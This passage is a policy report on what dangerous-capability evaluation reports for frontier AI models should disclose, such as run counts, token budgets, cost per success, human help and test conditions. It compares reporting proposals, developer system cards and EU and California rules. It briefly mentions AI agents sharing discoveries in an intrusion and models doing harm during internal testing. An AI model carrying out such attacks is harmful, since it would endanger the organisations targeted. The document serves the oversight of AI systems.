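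SaferAI's figures show a milder version of this even for ransomware against small businesses. The average of the human experts' combined estimates was higher than at least three quarters of the values in the spread, so a minority of very high values determined it. Murray and colleagues agree that people are bad at estimating such extremes by intuition and that a separate model of the worst outcomes would probably be more accurate. They also suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses exceed a given amount, which an average does not show.

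## What should an evaluation report say about scaling up?

To estimate harm from a test result, readers need to know how often the model succeeded, what each success cost, how much people helped the model and what the test left out. Developers and testers usually know most of this, but their published reports often omit some of it. Several organisations have proposed what a report should contain, each focusing on a different part of the problem.

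### What the proposals ask for

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the most detailed proposal, sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and interpretation.

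A complete evaluation report names the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the AI abilities that would make it possible. It gives the number of runs, a measure of uncertainty and the token or time limit. In most cases it should include both the average and the highest score, because a single dangerous answer can matter even when the average is low. The report also states what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion and how long staff had to consider the results before release. It forecasts how much the model might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it. For an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw, the forecast covers 12 to 24 months.

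STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a company can get full marks for a clear account of a badly designed test. The first version also leaves out uplift studies and expert attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. STREAM suggests that it could easily be extended to cybersecurity.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, starts from the attacker instead of the test. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's skills, money, materials and access to the rungs of a ladder. A state may already have nearly all the rungs it needs and a novice hardly any, so the same help from AI can bring one within reach of causing harm and leave the other far away. CSIS wants evaluators to establish six things:

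1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible
2. the attacker, and what that attacker already has
3. the bottleneck that the model removes or weakens
4. the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or the expertise required
5. the human help and physical constraints that remain
6. whether the same ability could also help defenders

The list does not mention the number of runs or statistical uncertainty. A report could therefore cover all six items and still rest on one lucky run.

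Irregular recommends that reports give the cost per success alongside the success rate, and the amount spent on any task the model never solved. That amount should include the cost of running the model and of helping it with tools or human assistance. A failure is more informative if experts spent a week trying to get the model unstuck.

McFadyen and colleagues found that scores depend heavily on the token budget, so they ask evaluators to report results across a range of budgets. They also want evaluators to state the rules of the test, such as whether a model could submit several answers and whether anyone told it which were right. Comparisons between older and newer models should use equal budgets.

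| What a report should state | STREAM | CSIS | Irregular | McFadyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker and harmful outcome | Yes | Yes | Partly, through the attacker's budget | No |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Limit on tokens, time or money | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with results at several limits |
| Cost per success | No | No | Yes | No |
| Human help during the test | Partly | Yes | Yes, as a cost | Partly, as feedback on answers |
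| Obstacles that remain outside the test | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Number of likely attackers and similar real targets | No | No | No | No |

According to all four proposals, a score means little unless the report describes the conditions that produced it. The proposals are largely compatible, so a report could follow all of them.

The largest gap is in the last row. An estimate of harm depends on the number of attackers and targets as much as on the success rate. Evaluators can't be expected to know how many criminals would try an attack, but they could describe the kind of real organisation their test network resembles and say how common such organisations are, or that nobody knows.

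The proposals also don't cover what happens when agents share their discoveries, which made a great difference in the Hugging Face intrusion. Only CSIS, by including concealment, comes close to covering how likely a failed attempt is to expose the attacker.

### How three developers' reports compare

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) used STREAM to check the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the researchers usually scored each test independently. All three then settled disagreements and invited the companies to object.

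| | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable criteria at least partly met | 11 of 20 on one test, 8 of 22 on another | At most 11 of 23 on any test | At most 5 of 19 on any test |
| Confidence interval on the virology test | No | No | Yes |
| Human expert score on the virology test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
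| Specific results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Sixteen of the 23 criteria were wholly or partly met by at least one of the three cards, but no single card came close to meeting 16. Reed and colleagues therefore think developers could improve quickly by copying one another. They chose companies that were already among the most open, so the results probably overstate how well the industry reported at the time. But STREAM did not exist when the companies wrote these cards, and the researchers have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over the years.

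Leaving out expert scores can change what a reader concludes from an evaluation. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had reached a worrying level. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the virology test in a harder format than the model did.

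In the other example, o3 scored 59% on the virology test, the same as OpenAI's older o1. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. The test's designers later published results for both models on the harder version they recommend, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier version may not have captured the improvement. OpenAI had said which version it used, but a reader who didn't know about the other one could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1.

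### Newer reports

OpenAI and Anthropic have since published some useful figures on repetition and cost. One benchmark, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%.

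A reader needs both figures to tell how much an attacker would gain by trying again. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same independent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 96% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved only 68.7%, so most of the tasks it failed at first were probably beyond it or nearly so.

Cost figures are rarer. Reports generally neglect cost, but Irregular names two exceptions, both from before the 2026 models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the model's success rate on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and the average cost per trial, for all trials and for successful ones. An update to OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave the average cost per success on Irregular's challenges.

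Readers can easily confuse these figures. The average cost of a successful trial leaves out the money spent on failures, which was nearly all of the spending in Irregular's network challenge. Readers of the Sonnet 4.5 card can avoid this mistake by dividing the average cost of all trials by the success rate, since the card gives both.

Statements about human help and test conditions are harder to compare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop new ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". By this account, the model needs little guidance, but someone has to provide the tools and access. Readers can't compare this claim with Irregular's report of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets unless each tester describes its targets' defences.

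OpenAI measured Astra's highest hacking scores with the commercial product's safeguards switched off, and noze notes that the company says so openly. To estimate how much harm ordinary customers could do, a reader would also need to know how hard those safeguards are to bypass.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that Anthropic's biology assessment of that model concerns a well-resourced team that lacks rare expertise, not a novice. Because Anthropic is clear about which attacker it means, a reader who disagrees at least knows which claim to dispute.

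The card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, gives more detail about the people in its tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's results on two harmless research scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare-earth metals. The participants had 16 hours. Graders estimated that their work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in time without the model. Both findings are opinions about what would have happened, so they are weaker evidence than a control group would provide.

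Anthropic also reports that no submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of little relevance. Poor scientific judgement therefore remains an obstacle. Participants had practical problems with the software too, which Anthropic does not necessarily blame on the model. Better software might remove those problems without any change to the model, so they are less likely to last.

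Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model has not crossed the company's higher biology threshold, but complains that outsiders cannot tell what score would have crossed it. Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three of the 2025 cards. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but had not said how it would combine results from several tests into a decision. Without such a rule, a developer can describe each small improvement as not quite enough, and outsiders have no agreed point at which to object.

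### Restating one result

AISI's April 2026 article on Claude Mythos Preview is more careful than most, so it is a fair test of how much the proposals would add. The table sorts what AISI published about The Last Ones under headings taken from the four proposals. It covers only that article because STREAM requires the important facts to appear in one document.

| Heading | Status | What the article gives |
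|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | Partly reported | Full takeover of a simulated company network, but not the damage that might follow |
| Attacker and existing resources | Partly reported | Someone who can direct the model and has network access, with no stated skill or budget |
| Bottleneck weakened | Partly reported | Linking dozens of steps across several machines, without evidence that this is what holds attackers back |
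| Change in speed, scale or expertise | Partly reported | An estimate that people would need 20 hours, but no time for the model |
| Model version and safeguards | Partly reported | The model's name, but not the exact checkpoint or the safeguards in place |
| Runs and success rate | Reported | 3 successes in 10 runs, and an average of 22 of 32 steps |
| Uncertainty | Partly reported | The range of steps completed across runs, but no interval for the success rate |
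| Token budget | Reported | 100 million tokens per run, with progress at smaller budgets |
| Cost per success | Not reported | |
| Human help | Partly reported | Testers directed the model and gave it network access, but it is unclear whether anyone helped during a run |
| Differences from real conditions | Reported | No active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts |
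| Remaining obstacles | Partly reported | Getting into the network and coping with good defences, but not profiting from the attack |
| Use to defenders | Partly reported | A statement that AI can improve defence, but no test of this |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion | Not reported | |
| Time to interpret the results | Not reported | |

AISI fully reported three of the 15 items, partly reported nine and did not report three. The fully reported items are among the most important because they keep readers from mistaking 3 successes in 10 for a success rate against defended companies.

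Reports could fill several of the gaps with one sentence each. One gap is the exact checkpoint tested, which mattered when AISI published better results from a newer checkpoint a month later. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, first said that Mythos appeared to have gained new capabilities, then explained that AISI had tested a newer version. If reports label every result with the model version, readers can distinguish a change in the model from a change in the test or a luckier set of runs.

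Filling other gaps would require more research. Only an uplift study could properly measure the change in speed, scale or expertise, though the article could still have said that there was no such study.

### What the law requires

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. The report must give the results of relevant evaluations and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also compare scores with human baselines where that makes sense, and describe the access and resources that internal and outside evaluators had.

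Signatories must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. This goes further than the 2025 cards, none of which included an example question from its chemical and biological tests. Most of this information goes to the regulator. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish more, but in less detail. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep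 the full version for five years.

Neither text calls for reporting the cost per success or sets a minimum number of runs. A company could therefore comply with the California law and still leave outsiders unable to judge how well a success would scale.

### Could the details help attackers?

Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers. If a tester's scaffold doubles a model's success rate, a published description of the scaffold is useful to anyone with access to the model. A sample question about a pathogen could contain dangerous information, and even a vague report may draw attackers' attention to a promising method.

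Most of the information readers need to judge scale, such as the number of runs, the token limit and the absence of defenders, is less sensitive because it does not explain how to carry out an attack. Cost per success is a harder case, because criminals can learn from a low figure that an attack is affordable. But defenders can use the same figure to decide what to protect first, as Irregular suggests, and a criminal with access to the model can discover the cost by trying the attack.

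STREAM lets developers black out dangerous details in an example question, such as the pathogen and the method, if enough is left to show how hard the question is. Developers can also withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if they give it to an independent body, such as AISI, and that body confirms this in the public report. Reed and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for elicitation methods, which companies may also want to keep secret for commercial reasons. CSIS wants developers to disclose enough for an audit without publishing instructions for misuse or exposing their intellectual property.

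Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a public document with redactions, includes a section on their scope. Without such a section, readers can't tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company.

Giving governments and auditors fuller versions of a report is a good way to handle hazardous detail, but everyone else then has to trust those readers. Outside testers depend on the companies they check. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies give access to unreleased models voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". CSIS wants Congress to fund access for independent evaluators and permanent government expertise, which would reduce this dependence.

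Testers can at least disclose the terms on which they worked. METR (2026) states in its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it worked under an unpaid agreement, wrote the first draft itself and gave Anthropic the chance to review and edit it before METR approved the final text. It adds that its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and are based on access to the model and some information from Anthropic. The tests concerned AI research rather than misuse, but the same disclosures would suit any evaluation. They help readers judge how much the tester could have found and how freely it could report.

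### Is there enough time to write them?

Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limits. Harder tests are more expensive to build. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI systems, estimated that a single unpublished software flaw for a new benchmark could cost $50,000 to $100,000.

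Under this pressure, testers may reasonably prefer to spend an extra day on more runs instead of more paperwork. But most of the proposals ask for facts that testers already have. They don't need another experiment to report that they made five runs, stopped at 10 million tokens and had three days. STREAM includes a three-page template and reports that a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria.

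These facts also matter more when the testing period is short. If a model failed every task in three days of restricted access, a report that gives only a score of zero is likely to reassure readers too much. Short testing periods are also a reason to report how much time was available to interpret the results. Outsiders could then see which releases were rushed, and a company might allow more time if it had to publish the number of days.

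Developers can add missing details and follow-up tests to a report after release, but this doesn't work for a result that should have stopped the release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) has a dated list of changes, and later in September OpenAI added results from updated versions of some alignment tests. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research argues that even a report on release day can come too late, because a dangerous model may do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face intrusion supports this view, since the main model involved was one OpenAI had not released.

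### Will anyone read them?

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report devotes more than 65 pages to the first of its threat models. Few ministers or journalists will read that much, and adding 28 criteria for every test would make these reports longer. A company could also disclose everything and still make an unwelcome result hard to find.

A minister may need only a one-paragraph summary, an outside researcher needs enough detail to check the reasoning, and an auditor needs the original records. Developers can serve the minister and the researcher with a single document that opens with the summary, which also follows STREAM's rule against scattering the evidence. They can give the auditor a confidential version.

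The summary has the most influence because newspapers repeat its wording, so it should include the conditions that limit the result. For The Last Ones, one sentence could cover the starting access, the lack of active defenders, the number of runs and the token limit.
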